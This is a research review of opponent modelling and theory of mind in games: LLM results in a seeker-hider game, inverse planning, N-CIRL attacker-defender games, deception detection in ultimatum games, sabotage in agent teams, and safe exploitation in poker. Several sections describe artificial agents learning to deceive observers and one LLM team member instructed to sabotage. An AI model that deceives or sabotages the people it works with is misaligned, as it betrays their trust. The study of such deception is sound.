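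Many of the models did worse against the second-order opponent than they would have by tossing a coin. The table shows average points per match for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with sizes in billions of parameters.

| Player | As seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | −4.9 | −11.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | −13.0 | −16.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | −13.5 | −14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, after training on good moves | 2.3 | −1.2 |
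| Coin toss (expected) | 0 | 0 |

A score of −16.1 means winning only 34% of rounds. The largest model did worse than the smallest of the three, and giving other models more time to reason did not consistently help. Training on examples of good moves brought the seven-billion-parameter model close to even, but it still lost by 14.7 points as hider against OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

The researchers also asked models to write down the opponent's likely strategy, its next move and the best reply before choosing. With this structured output, GPT-5.4 gained 9.0 points per match as hider against the second-order opponent, equivalent to winning four or five more rounds out of 50. Its gain of 1.7 points as seeker could be due to chance. The same kind of format lowered one Qwen model's scores against the win-stay, lose-switch program by about 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider.

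A model may not use a prediction it has written down. In a separate test, the untrained seven-billion-parameter Qwen model always chose the move it had just described as best. But when it was the seeker, that move was the right reply to its own prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions. Asking for intermediate steps gave the model more chances to make a mistake.

### Using a belief and inferring one

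Better play also didn't require better predictions. When Xie and colleagues asked a Qwen model trained on good moves how likely each of the opponent's moves was, its average squared error was 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always answering 50%. When the opponent has only two options, a player needs to know only which is more likely, so it can play well even with very inaccurate probabilities.

The researchers then trained the seven-billion-parameter model directly on the opponent's probabilities. Its error was 0.012 when they gave it the opponent's order and settings, and 0.052 when they didn't. Further training that left out this information half the time improved predictions overall but made them worse for zero-order opponents.

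Tests of GPT-5.4 separated its ability to use an opponent's beliefs from its ability to infer them. In 54 decisions from six recorded matches, the model first reported how likely it thought the opponent considered each of the model's possible moves, and then chose a move. It picked the best move in 66.7% of cases. When the researchers replaced its report with the opponent's true belief, this rose to 96.3%. True beliefs also led to better choices than beliefs shuffled between decisions, so the improvement came from the beliefs' content, not just from having numbers.

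Without that help, GPT-5.4's reports of the opponent's beliefs were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. Asking it to report beliefs did not reliably improve its predictions, and a small trial found no clear benefit from asking for another level of nesting. But when the researchers gave it the opponent's exact rules, it carried out the nested calculations almost perfectly, so its main difficulty was finding out what the opponent believed rather than reasoning about that belief.

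This result may not generalise, because the game has only two moves and newer models may be better at inference. Using the true belief was also easy, because a hider who knows where the seeker expects it to be can go to the other place. GPT-5.4 made these choices on recorded histories, where the opponent could not react to its improved play. Still, a planner that misjudges what its opponent believes won't fix the problem by adding a level of reasoning that depends on the same judgement.

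### When modelling minds is worth the cost

Some researchers doubt that social behaviour requires theory of mind. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) cites simulations of finite-state machines, programs that move between a few fixed states according to simple rules. As they evolved together, they came to coordinate, cooperate and fight. The paper also describes a US defence research programme that built AI coaches for simulated search and rescue teams. The participants could do well without much social interaction, so the coaches' theory of mind was largely redundant.

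De Weerd and colleagues' 2013 paper offers some support for this objection. In additional experiments with rock, paper, scissors, agents seemed to gain more from remembering the opponent's past behaviour than from modelling its mind. In the more complex bidding game, however, theory of mind had benefits that memory alone did not.

But reactive rules work less well when an opponent figures them out or the situation is unfamiliar. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which lost badly to the second-order opponent, averaged 48 out of 50 points in one role against the program that repeats winning moves and switches after losses. In the negotiation game, agents that relied on experience failed when every board was new.

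Gurney proposes a way for an AI system to decide when to use theory of mind in a conflict. The system adds up three quantities, each multiplied by a weight, and starts modelling the other agent's mind if the total exceeds a threshold:

w₁ · I + w₂ · (1 − A) + w₃ · |R − 1| > threshold

Here I is how much the two sides' information differs, and A is how easily the system can find a solution without theory of mind. R is the system's sophistication divided by its estimate of the opponent's. After modelling the other agent, the system can still reject the result if the evidence is weak or the situation is too complicated. It stops adding levels when it reaches its limit or when the likely benefit of another level doesn't justify the extra reasoning.

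If all three weights and the threshold are set to 1, for example, a negotiation with I = 0.8, A = 0.3 and R = 1.25 totals 1.75, so the system would model the other side. A simple game against an equal, with I = 0.1 and A = 0.9, totals 0.2, so it would not. These numbers are illustrative, because Gurney leaves the weights open and has not yet tested the model in simulations.

Gurney calls a difference in information necessary for theory of mind to be useful, but the formula adds its terms together, so the other two can exceed the threshold even when I is zero. Gurney acknowledges this and suggests multiplying the terms instead. An agent also bases its first estimate of its opponent's sophistication on its own, which pushes R towards 1. A planner might therefore start modelling a much more sophisticated opponent only after it had begun to lose.

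A more basic problem is that a game can have an easy solution and still reward theory of mind. In rock, paper, scissors, a system can find the equilibrium immediately, so A is high and the formula weighs against modelling the opponent. But playing the equilibrium earns zero on average, while de Weerd and colleagues' first-order agents won most of their rounds against simpler opponents. How much theory of mind helps in such a game depends on how predictable the opponent is, which is not one of the three quantities.

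Gurney also cites the 2022 negotiation study as evidence that higher-order reasoning is harmful in simple environments once the computation it requires is taken into account. The study's simulations did not penalize agents for computation, and higher-order reasoning brought small benefits even on the unchanging board. Against a zero-order competitor, first-order reasoning is worth at most about 2 points per game on a familiar board, but up to 22 on a new one. A second level adds nothing against that competitor on the familiar board, so under Gurney's stopping rule it would not justify any extra computation.

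## Inferring goals that the other agent has reason to hide

A planner usually has to infer the other agent's goals from that agent's behaviour, and a rival may act in ways meant to mislead the planner about its goals.

### Reading goals from actions

A planner reasons from a goal to an action. Inverse planning runs the same reasoning backwards. The observer asks how likely the action would be under each possible goal, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

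P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer computes the right-hand side for every goal and scales the results so that they add up to 1. Researchers call the method inverse reinforcement learning when it infers a reward function (a payoff for each outcome).

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* applies the idea to a seller who watches a buyer. The buyer takes one of two paths, one leading to an apple and the other to an orange, and eats the fruit at the end. The seller sees the choice and knows both distances, but doesn't know which fruit the buyer prefers. The seller then sets prices for another apple and another orange, and the buyer buys one. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

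In an invented example of this inference, an apple lover gets a utility of 8 from an apple and 2 from an orange, an orange lover gets the reverse, and each step of walking subtracts 1. The seller initially considers the two types equally likely and assumes that buyers choose by a softmax with a precision of 0.5. The table shows what the seller concludes if the buyer takes the apple.

| Steps to apple | Steps to orange | Chance that an apple lover takes the apple | Chance that an orange lover takes the apple | Seller's belief that the buyer is an apple lover |
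|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 99% | 27% | 79% |
| 5 | 5 | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 7 | 3 | 73% | 1% | 99% |

The choice is stronger evidence when it costs the buyer more. All three conclusions are sound as long as the buyer doesn't care what the seller thinks.

### A buyer who knows the seller is watching

The buyer should care what the seller concludes about its preferences, because that affects the prices. If prices are whole numbers, a seller convinced the buyer is an apple lover will charge 7 for the apple and 3 for the orange. An apple lover still prefers the apple at those prices, but gains only 1 from buying it. If the seller mistakes an apple lover for an orange lover, it reverses the prices, and the buyer can get the apple for 3 and gain 5, which is 4 more than if the seller had identified it correctly.

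Deception is worthwhile only if the buyer gains more from it than it gives up. When the apple is seven steps away and the orange three, a buyer who prefers apples gets 1 from walking to the apple and −1 from walking to the orange. Pretending to prefer oranges therefore gives up 2, but it gains the buyer 4, because the seller sees it take the orange, becomes 79% sure that the buyer prefers oranges, and sets the prices accordingly. When both fruits are five steps away, pretending gives up 6, and the buyer does better to be honest.

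The seller in this example has first-order theory of mind, and the deceptive buyer has second-order theory of mind. A third-order seller knows that both types of buyer will take the orange when it is much nearer, so it learns nothing from seeing them do so. It can then earn at most 5 on average, compared with 7 if it knew what each buyer wanted.

In the study's simulations, buyers acted deceptively and sellers were suspicious of them. The study measured both behaviours by mutual information, which is how much a buyer's choice reveals about its preferences on average. Deceptive buyers lowered it, and suspicious sellers reinterpreted or ignored the buyers' choices. Earlier researchers had given competing agents an explicit bonus for hiding their intentions. In this study, neither side got a bonus for lying or for distrust. Both behaviours arose because the agents pursued their payoffs using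 a model of the other side.

### When only the attacker knows the goal

*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) treats the problem as a game between an attacker with a secret goal and a defender who wants to stop the attacker from achieving it. Its main application is computer security, where a thief who wants payment details and a saboteur who wants to shut down machinery may at first break into a network in the same way. The table compares this approach, N-CIRL, with two earlier ones.

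| Method | What the observer assumes about the other agent | What the observer is trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | It pursues its goal as if nobody were watching. | Recover the goal |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | It is on the same team and wants the observer to learn. | Achieve the common goal |
| N-CIRL | It wants the opposite of what the observer wants, and may mislead. | Lose as little as possible |

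N-CIRL is a zero-sum Markov game, in which the state changes depending on what both players do. At the start, the attacker's goal, θ, is drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, but only the attacker learns θ. In each round, the players see the current state, act at the same time, and then see each other's action. The attacker receives a reward that depends on θ, and the defender loses the same amount. Neither sees the rewards during play, because the defender could otherwise infer θ from its losses.

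Suppose the attacker takes action a in state s. The belief about its goal changes from b to b′ as follows:

b′(θ) = π(a | s, θ) b(θ) / Σ π(a | s, θ′) b(θ′)

The sum runs over all possible goals θ′. The naive seller used the same rule, but its π described a buyer that simply went after what it liked. In N-CIRL, π is the attacker's full strategy for the game, including any misdirection. If every kind of attacker would open with the same move, seeing that move leaves the belief unchanged.

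The defender can't calculate b′ because it doesn't know the attacker's strategy. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem with an auxiliary game, called the dual game, in which the attacker chooses its own goal and receives a bonus that depends on the choice. The defender replaces the probability of each goal with another number, which it updates from the actions and states it observes, without assuming anything about how the attacker chooses. An existing theorem guarantees that the equilibrium strategy the defender finds this way is also an equilibrium strategy for the original game.

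The defender also avoids an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs, because the attacker has a secret but knows everything that the defender knows.

### A thief and a guard

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of learning during play with an example in which a thief can rob a museum or a gallery in each of two rounds. The thief values a theft from the museum at 2/3 and one from the gallery at 1/3, and gets half as much if the guard is in the same building. The guard has old records suggesting that thieves prefer the gallery. A guard who trusts the records goes to the gallery both times, so the thief robs the museum twice and gets a total of 4/3.

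Another guard ignores the records and tosses a coin in the first round. The thief goes to the museum and gets 1/2 on average. The guard sees this and protects the museum in the second round, so the thief gets 1/3. The thief's total falls to 5/6.

But this thief doesn't try to mislead the guard. It could visit the gallery first, which would earn it only 1/4 on average. If the guard then protected the gallery, the thief could take 2/3 from the museum, for a total of 11/12. The thief loses 1/4 on the first visit but gains 1/3 on the second, so it could exploit the guard's simple inference from the first visit in the same way that the seller's inference from the orange can be exploited.

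A guard who learns from the first visit still loses less to this thief, even when that visit is a feint, than a guard who tosses a coin both times and loses 1. But if the thief values the two buildings more equally, with the museum worth less than 0.6 and the gallery more than 0.4, the thief gives up so little by feinting that the guard would lose less by tossing a coin both times.

### The cyber-security experiment

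The larger test used attack graphs, which are maps of how an intruder can move through a computer system. Each node is a condition, such as control of a machine, and each link is an exploit leading from one condition to another. In every round, the attacker picks exploits to try and the defender picks exploits to block. An unblocked exploit works 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues generated 20 random graphs of each size from 6 to 10 nodes and drew the attacker's goal from ten possibilities.

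The attacker earned less on average against the N-CIRL defender than against one that had inferred a goal from past attacks and played the equilibrium strategy for that goal. Zhang and colleagues think this is because an attacker eventually has to act on its goal to achieve it, so it can't keep up the deception indefinitely.

The comparison favours N-CIRL because the goal the other defender had inferred was generally not the attacker's current one. Part of N-CIRL's advantage may come simply from being able to update its beliefs. A defender that started with the same uncertainty but updated its beliefs naively would have been a better test of how much allowing for deception helps.

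### Passing for a random player

N-CIRL assumes that the defender can work out an equilibrium strategy. Theory-of-mind agents are more limited, because an agent of a given order cannot represent one that reasons more deeply than it does. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies how a deeper reasoner can exploit this limit and what the shallower one can do about it.

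The main example is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers a receiver some share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing.

The receiver knows about two kinds of sender. One makes random offers, with every amount equally likely. The other, a threshold sender, wants to keep as much as possible and needs to keep a minimum share of either 0.1 or 0.5. It opens with an offer close to zero and raises it after each refusal until the receiver accepts or the offer reaches its limit. After that, it repeats the same offer.

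The receiver distinguishes these senders well by inverse planning. It refuses low offers from a threshold sender to get higher ones later, but accepts any offer from a random sender, because refusing doesn't affect what that sender offers next.

A deeper sender can simulate all of this. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. Then it cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting. A sender whose minimum share is 0.1 ends up with 40% more than the receiver expects it to keep, and one whose minimum is 0.5 ends up with 70% more.

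A run of low offers does not make the receiver suspicious. A random sender is exactly as likely to offer 0.1 twelve times in a row as to make any other particular sequence of twelve offers, and Bayes' rule only compares the available hypotheses with one another. The threshold hypotheses fit the opening offer badly, so the random hypothesis remains the most probable, however strange the sequence looks as a whole.

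### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

Alon and colleagues give the receiver two further tests of whether each hypothesis is good in absolute terms. They call the resulting agent an ℵ-IPOMDP (aleph-IPOMDP), after the interactive POMDP they built it on.

1. **Typical behaviour.** The receiver checks whether the sender's actions look like what a sender of that type would produce. If a type's actions don't depend on the past, the receiver can compare how often each action occurs with how often it should. Otherwise, it simulates many sequences of offers from that type and compresses them with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. A repetitive sequence shrinks more than a varied one, so twelve identical offers stand out from the simulated random ones.
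2. **Typical payoff.** The receiver simulates how much it would have earned by now from a sender of that type, and checks whether its actual total is within the normal range. A truly random sender offers an average of 6 units over 12 rounds, and the total comes to less than 4 only about 3% of the time.

If a type fails either test, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. If no type is left, the receiver concludes that it is facing someone outside its model. It then stops planning from its beliefs and switches to a defensive policy, which in the ultimatum game is to refuse every offer until the end.

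Refusing everything also hurts the receiver, but it works as a threat. Alon and colleagues assume that the deeper sender knows the tests and can predict when they will fail, so it has to weigh each greedy offer against the risk of earning nothing more.

The threat made the deceptive senders vary their offers more and keep the receiver's total within the permitted range, though they still posed as random. The sender with the lower minimum share kept this up until passing the tests would have required unprofitable offers. It then let the test fail and ended the game. The sender with the higher minimum took part only when the tests were lenient. In Alon and colleagues' example, the ratio of the sender's total to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

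The remedy reliably makes the split more equal, but it may do so by shrinking the total, so a lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the receiver is better off. If the sender's total fell from 8 to 3.6 and the receiver's from 4 to 3, the ratio would drop by 40% even though both ended up with less. With some settings the receiver did about as well as it had without the tests, but with others its reward fell by more than half.

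### Deceiving the deceiver

Alon and colleagues also tested the method in a zero-sum game. The players play 12 rounds using one of two payoff tables, chosen at random at the start. Each table lists the row player's gains, which are the column player's losses. The row player may know which table is in use, but the column player never does. They see each other's moves but don't see their payoffs until the end.

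| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1, top row** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Game 1, bottom row** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **Game 2, top row** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Game 2, bottom row** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An informed row player who expects the column player to choose at random prefers the top row in game 1 and the bottom row in game 2. A column player who expects this can infer the game from the row chosen and pick the column that avoids any loss.

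A row player that reasons more deeply therefore begins with the bottom row in game 1. The column player concludes that they are playing game 2, picks the left column, and loses 4 points. The deceptive row player's average lead was 7 points per round, out of a possible 8.

A column player that reasons one level deeper than the bluffing row player expects the bluff. It recognises game 1 and picks the right column, so the row player loses 2 per round. The row player has no model of such an opponent, so it attributes the unexpected choices to chance.

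With the new tests, the row player notices that the column player's behaviour is atypical. The payoff test doesn't help here because the payoffs are hidden. The row player then switches to minimax, the choice with the best worst case. In game 1 this is the top row, where its payoff is never below 0. The column player's best reply is the middle column, and both get 0. The row player could also have played minimax from the beginning without detecting anything, but it would have given up its bluff.

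### The cost of false alarms

After a mistaken alarm, the row player in the zero-sum game loses only the chance to exploit its opponent, but in the ultimatum game both sides lose money they could have shared. If the receiver wrongly breaks off with a random sender after four rounds, it loses an average of 0.5 in each of the remaining eight rounds, or two-thirds of what it could have expected from the whole game.

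Such mistakes are hard to avoid when the test runs in every round and a failure is permanent. If the receiver accepted only totals between the 10th and 90th percentiles of its simulations, a random sender would fail 20% of the time in a single round and could still fail in later ones. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings for the two tests, and none was best against all the senders. Strict settings led the receiver to abandon random senders and earn very little.

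The tests detect only that the sender's behavior doesn't fit the receiver's model. An unexpectedly generous sender can trigger the alarm, and so can an honest one if the model is slightly wrong. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of fit, which would allow a milder response than permanent refusal. They also point out that an oversensitive alarm would produce something like paranoia without any deep reasoning about other minds.

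### Teams with a hidden adversary

The same problem arises in ad hoc teamwork, where an agent joins a team of strangers. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists the field's usual assumptions: the agent hasn't coordinated with its teammates in advance, can't control them, and can rely on them to collaborate.

Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, argued that the last assumption is unsafe in settings such as power grids, where agents from different plants may need to coordinate without having met. An adversary might secretly control one of them. An agent might also need to respond differently to an adversary than to a merely unskilled teammate, although both hinder the team. In this position paper, which contains no experiments, they ask researchers to specify which adversaries may join, how varied they are,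 and what counts as success when someone is trying to make the team fail.

Inverse planning can distinguish sabotage from clumsiness only if they lead to different behaviour. A cook who drops plates at random should drop them no more often during the busiest hour than at other times. A saboteur has reason to wait for that hour, because dropped plates do the most damage then. A saboteur who expects the team to check for this pattern can spread out the accidents, but will do less damage as a result.

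Recent work has made agents more robust to unfamiliar partners without trying to identify enemies. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, train a policy π against the least favourable mix of partners, β:

max over π of min over β of U(π, β)

Here U is the policy's average payoff with that mix. At the solution, no other mix of the same training partners would give the agent a lower average. In cooperative tasks that included a simulated kitchen, agents trained with this method were more robust than agents trained with copies of themselves or with an even mix of partners.

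This method chooses training partners adversarially, but none of the partners is rewarded for the team's failure. Villin and colleagues assume that everyone's objectives partly overlap, and their training partners differ in how much they care about the group's reward and how much they dislike losses.

An agent can also be trained to minimise regret, the gap between what it earned with some partners and the most any policy could have earned with them. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) uses regret to generate new partners during training. It alternates between improving the agent and creating teammates that expose its weaknesses. With unseen teammates, it substantially outperformed earlier methods in two standard tests, the cooking game Overcooked and a foraging game.

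Regret is a useful target because it directs training towards partners with whom the agent could do better. For the same reason, it may do little to prepare an agent for a determined saboteur. If a teammate can ruin the task whatever the others do, every policy gets zero reward with that teammate, so the regret is also zero.

Some teams resist sabotage without recognising it. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) had teams of agents rank items by their usefulness for surviving on the Moon or at sea. One member received the worst possible ranking and an instruction to sabotage the team, but performance barely fell. The paper attributes this to group discussion, which dilutes any opinion far from the average and so also kept the teams from making good use of their experts. Dilution would offer less protection against a saboteur that pushed for only a few plausible mistakes, because its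 ranking would be closer to the average.

### Steering a rival towards revealing choices

The observer can also act so that the other agent has to make a choice that gives evidence about its goal, rather than just waiting to see what it does. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, built a robot that looks for critical decision points, where people with different goals would do different things next. One example is a crossroads where each road leads to a different goal.

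The robot starts with a list of possible goals and policies a person might use to reach each one. For every situation, it adds up how much the predicted actions differ between each pair of goals, and treats the situation as critical if the total exceeds a threshold. It then searches a few moves ahead for actions that advance its own task and lead the person towards a critical situation.

In a cooperative cooking simulation with 30 recipes, the robot did jobs that were useful for many dishes, such as fetching water, and left the person to take the step that revealed the recipe. The pair needed 0.7 extra steps on average, compared with at least 7 for each of the other methods.

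The competitive test was hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots that could see only what was in front of them. The hider headed for one of several hiding places by a route the seeker didn't know. If it saw the seeker, it made a standard evasive move and then returned to its route.

The seeker learned to use this reaction. It showed itself so that the hider would flee towards a critical decision point, then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went next. A seeker that only chased the hider kept triggering the evasive move, which interfered with its estimate of the hider's plan.

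In simulation, the new method caught the hider sooner than random exploration or chasing did in all four environments. In trials with real robots, five for each of six hiding strategies, it took an average of 27 steps. Random exploration took 39 more steps, and chasing took 24 more.

These hiders used no clever methods to hide their goals. In the trials with real robots, one of the researchers steered the hider and followed a strategy from the seeker's list. Ghose and colleagues assume that people act rationally, make no mistakes and keep the same goal throughout. Their hider also returned to its route as soon as the seeker was out of sight, although a cautious person might suspect that the seeker was still watching.

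A hider that understood the method could take the wrong turning at the crossroads and double back later. The robot's measure of a critical decision point reflects how differently people with different goals would act, but not how much one of them would lose by imitating another. Against a strategic rival, the best place to watch is where the rival would lose more by imitating someone with a different goal than it could gain. If the seller could choose where to put the fruit, it should place both five steps away, where an apple lover would have to give up 6 to save 4.

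## Limiting the loss when the opponent model is wrong

Even a planner that allows for deception may misjudge its opponent. It may have seen too few moves, the opponent may have changed, or the planner's list of opponent types may not include the right one. In some games, a planner can limit its losses from such mistakes without knowing what they are.

### What equilibrium play protects and what it forgoes

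In a two-player zero-sum game, a player using an equilibrium strategy doesn't need an opponent model, because the strategy guarantees at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. Programs such as Libratus, which beat top professionals at two-player Texas hold'em, are designed to play as close to equilibrium as they can (Jeary and Turrini, 2023, *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*).

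But equilibrium strategies win little from weak players. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) measured this in a version of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, counting winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 on this scale. One test opponent, A60, was a failed experiment with glaring weaknesses. A near-equilibrium program beat A60 by only 93, while a counter-strategy computed from records of A60's play beat it by 2,170.

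The same counter-strategy lost to all seven of the other programs it faced, by between 305 and 701. Small errors in the model also reduced winnings. Two of the programs differed only in how long the same algorithm had run, yet the counter-strategy designed for one won 75 against the other, 30% less than the 106 won by the counter-strategy designed for that opponent.

In matching pennies, this trade-off is unavoidable. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) compares a player's payoff with the most it could have earned against the same opponent. A player who always trusts its prediction falls short by 0 if the prediction is right, but by up to 2 if it is wrong, because it can lose 1 instead of winning 1. A player who tosses a coin falls short by up to 1 in both cases. For any strategy, the largest shortfall with a right prediction and the largest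 with a wrong one add up to at least 2, so reducing one means accepting more of the other. The trade-off can be less severe in games with more moves.

### The restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues addressed this problem by building doubt about the model into the game. To compute a restricted Nash response, the focal agent assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise plays to hurt the focal agent as much as possible. The focal agent can't tell which kind of opponent it is facing. It solves this modified game and plays its part of the equilibrium. If *p* is 0, the result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and if *p* is 1, it is a best response to the model.

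Suppose the opponent in matching pennies is modeled as showing heads 70% of the time, and *p* is 0.5. The hostile opponent can cancel out this bias by showing heads 30% of the time. Heads and tails are then equally likely overall, and the focal agent tosses a coin. This works for any *p* up to 5/7 (about 71%). Above that, heads is more likely even if the hostile opponent always shows tails, so the focal agent always plays heads. At the threshold, the chance of facing a hostile opponent is 2 in 7, the same as the threshold chance of facing an opponent that simulates the planner in the earlier precision example.

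The hostile opponent must be free to respond to the focal agent's strategy. If the focal agent instead assumed that the opponent would toss a coin whenever it departed from the model, then at *p* = 0.5 the focal agent would expect heads 60% of the time and always play heads, the most exploitable choice.

Matching pennies allows almost no compromise, because the response jumps from choosing by coin toss to always playing heads. A useful compromise is possible in rock, paper, scissors. Suppose the modeled opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

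| *p* | Restricted Nash response | Average payoff if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | All three moves equally often | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper two-thirds of the time, rock one-third | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle strategy gets two-thirds of the possible gain with a third of the exploitability because it never plays scissors, the move that loses to rock. A simpler compromise is to play paper in a random third of the rounds and the equilibrium strategy in the rest. This has the same exploitability but gains only 0.08, because it still plays scissors two-ninths of the time.

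Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy earns more against the modeled opponent than a restricted Nash response without also being more exploitable. In poker, they found that giving up a little of the gain against the model could make a counter-strategy much less exploitable. But they calculated this gain as if the model were right, so a bad model can still leave the agent with an unprofitable strategy.

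Exploiting an opponent sometimes carries no risk. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, give an example from noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Starting in the centre or in a corner leads to a draw against perfect play, but a particular opponent may know how to answer only one of these openings. Even a player with very little confidence in its model should choose the opening it expects this opponent to handle badly, because it loses nothing if the model is wrong.

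### Trusting the model only where there is data

A single value of *p* treats every part of the model as equally reliable. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that this was a problem when they built models from limited records of play. They tested restricted Nash responses against an overly aggressive poker program. With fewer than 100,000 recorded games, increasing *p* made the responses more exploitable and also less profitable against that program.

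Even a million records of the program playing against itself were no use. The program never entered some situations, so the records didn't show what it would do there. The researchers' model filled these gaps by assuming that the program would call (match the other player's bet). The restricted responses then exploited this assumed habit of calling.

Data-biased responses replace the single *p* with a separate confidence for each decision the opponent might face. Under one rule Johanson and Bowling tried, confidence rises in equal steps with each observation of that decision and reaches a chosen maximum after ten. If the maximum is 0.9, five observations give a confidence of 0.45. For a decision the agent has never observed, its confidence is 0, so it prepares for the worst the opponent could do there.

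With this rule, using 100 or 1,000 recorded games brought only a small improvement over equilibrium play but did little harm. The rule also made records of the program playing itself useful, though records of it playing an opponent that never folded were more useful because they showed the program in more situations. The tests were easier than real play in one respect, because every record showed both players' cards, while a player who folds in a real game usually keeps its cards hidden.

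Another of Johanson and Bowling's rules sets the confidence to *n*/(*s* + *n*) after *n* observations, where *s* is a constant. If *s* is 1, the confidence is 50% after one observation and 90% after nine. They showed that the resulting strategy has the best worst-case payoff over a family of priors, each worth at most *s* imaginary observations per decision. The agent therefore doesn't have to commit to one prior about an opponent it has never met.

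More data about an opponent doesn't make up for a faulty learning method. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) shows that existing methods can fail to converge to an opponent's true strategy even if the opponent never changes it.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

All the methods so far accept some expected loss if the model is wrong. An agent can sometimes exploit an opponent without accepting this loss. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) describes an agent that risks no more than it has already gained from its opponent's mistakes. Ganzfried and Sandholm had once conjectured that exploitation always requires accepting an expected loss, but they later disproved this.

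The rule depends on gifts, which are moves that lower the opponent's expected payoff even against an equilibrium strategy. Matching pennies has no gifts, because the equilibrium strategy is to choose heads or tails with equal probability, and every strategy does equally well against that. An agent following the rule could therefore never exploit an opponent in this game, even one that always showed heads.

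Suppose the opponent can also forfeit a round, which gives the focal agent 0.5. Tossing a coin is still the focal agent's equilibrium strategy, and the value of the game is still 0. The focal agent starts with a budget of 0 and tosses a coin. If the opponent forfeits once, the budget rises to 0.5.

The focal agent can now play any strategy with an exploitability of up to 0.5. If it expects the opponent to show heads, it can show heads 75% of the time. If the opponent shows heads, the focal agent's expected payoff in that round is 0.5, and the budget rises to 1, so the focal agent can then show heads every time. If the opponent shows tails, the expected payoff is −0.5, so the budget falls to 0 and the focal agent goes back to tossing a coin.

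The budget is based on expected payoffs, so luck in the focal agent's own random choices doesn't affect it. Over the whole match, the agent's expected total payoff is at least what it could have guaranteed by playing the equilibrium strategy in every round. An opponent could make a deliberate mistake to lure the agent away from equilibrium, but it could never expect to gain more afterward than it lost by the mistake.

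In a large game, nobody can compute an exact equilibrium, so the agent has no perfectly safe strategy to start from. Jeary and Turrini adapted the rule for this case by measuring gifts against the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting strategy. The agent's expected payoff then never falls below that worst case.

### Checking each strategy before playing it

A planner may also accept losing a fixed amount for the chance of a larger gain. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, present a method that caps exploitability and checks each new strategy against that cap before use. They tested it mainly on Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker with six cards and two betting rounds. The game is small enough for a computer to calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against any strategy.

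The agent begins with an equilibrium strategy. At six points in a match of 800 hands, it goes through these steps.

1. **Look for habits.** The agent counts how often the opponent takes each action in 12 kinds of situation. It accepts that there is a habit only if a confidence interval for the frequency lies more than 10 percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency. If the test's statistical assumptions hold, the chance of any false alarm during the match is at most 5%.
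2. **Build a cautious model.** The agent assumes the smallest departure from equilibrium that lies within the interval.
3. **Compute a response.** It solves a restricted game of the kind Johanson and Bowling used, trying values of *p* between 0 and 0.9.
4. **Check the response.** It calculates the most that any opponent could win against the complete strategy. If this exceeds the value of the game by more than 0.15 chips per hand, the agent discards the strategy and uses one with a lower *p*.

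Li and Huang tested the method against 24 scripted opponents, ten runs each. Half the opponents made one or two serious blunders, and half deviated slightly from equilibrium at every decision. The table compares the method with three alternatives. Gains are in chips per hand above the value of the game, averaged over the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Average gain | Highest exploitability |
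|---|---|---|
| Confidence-scheduled, with a cap of 0.15 | +0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with *p* fixed at 0.5 | +0.193 | 0.143 |
| Best response to the model half the time, equilibrium otherwise | +0.227 | 2.04 |
| Oracle that knows the opponent's strategy | +1.169 | 6.11 |

The simple mixture gained slightly more than the new method, but at its worst it was more than 13 times as exploitable as the cap allowed. Most of the improvement in safety came from using a restricted response, since a fixed *p* of 0.5 did almost as well as the full method. That value happened to be safe with these opponents, but in a test on six of them, a fixed *p* of 0.7 exceeded the cap by 65%. The full method ensures that the agent never plays a strategy that exceeds the cap.

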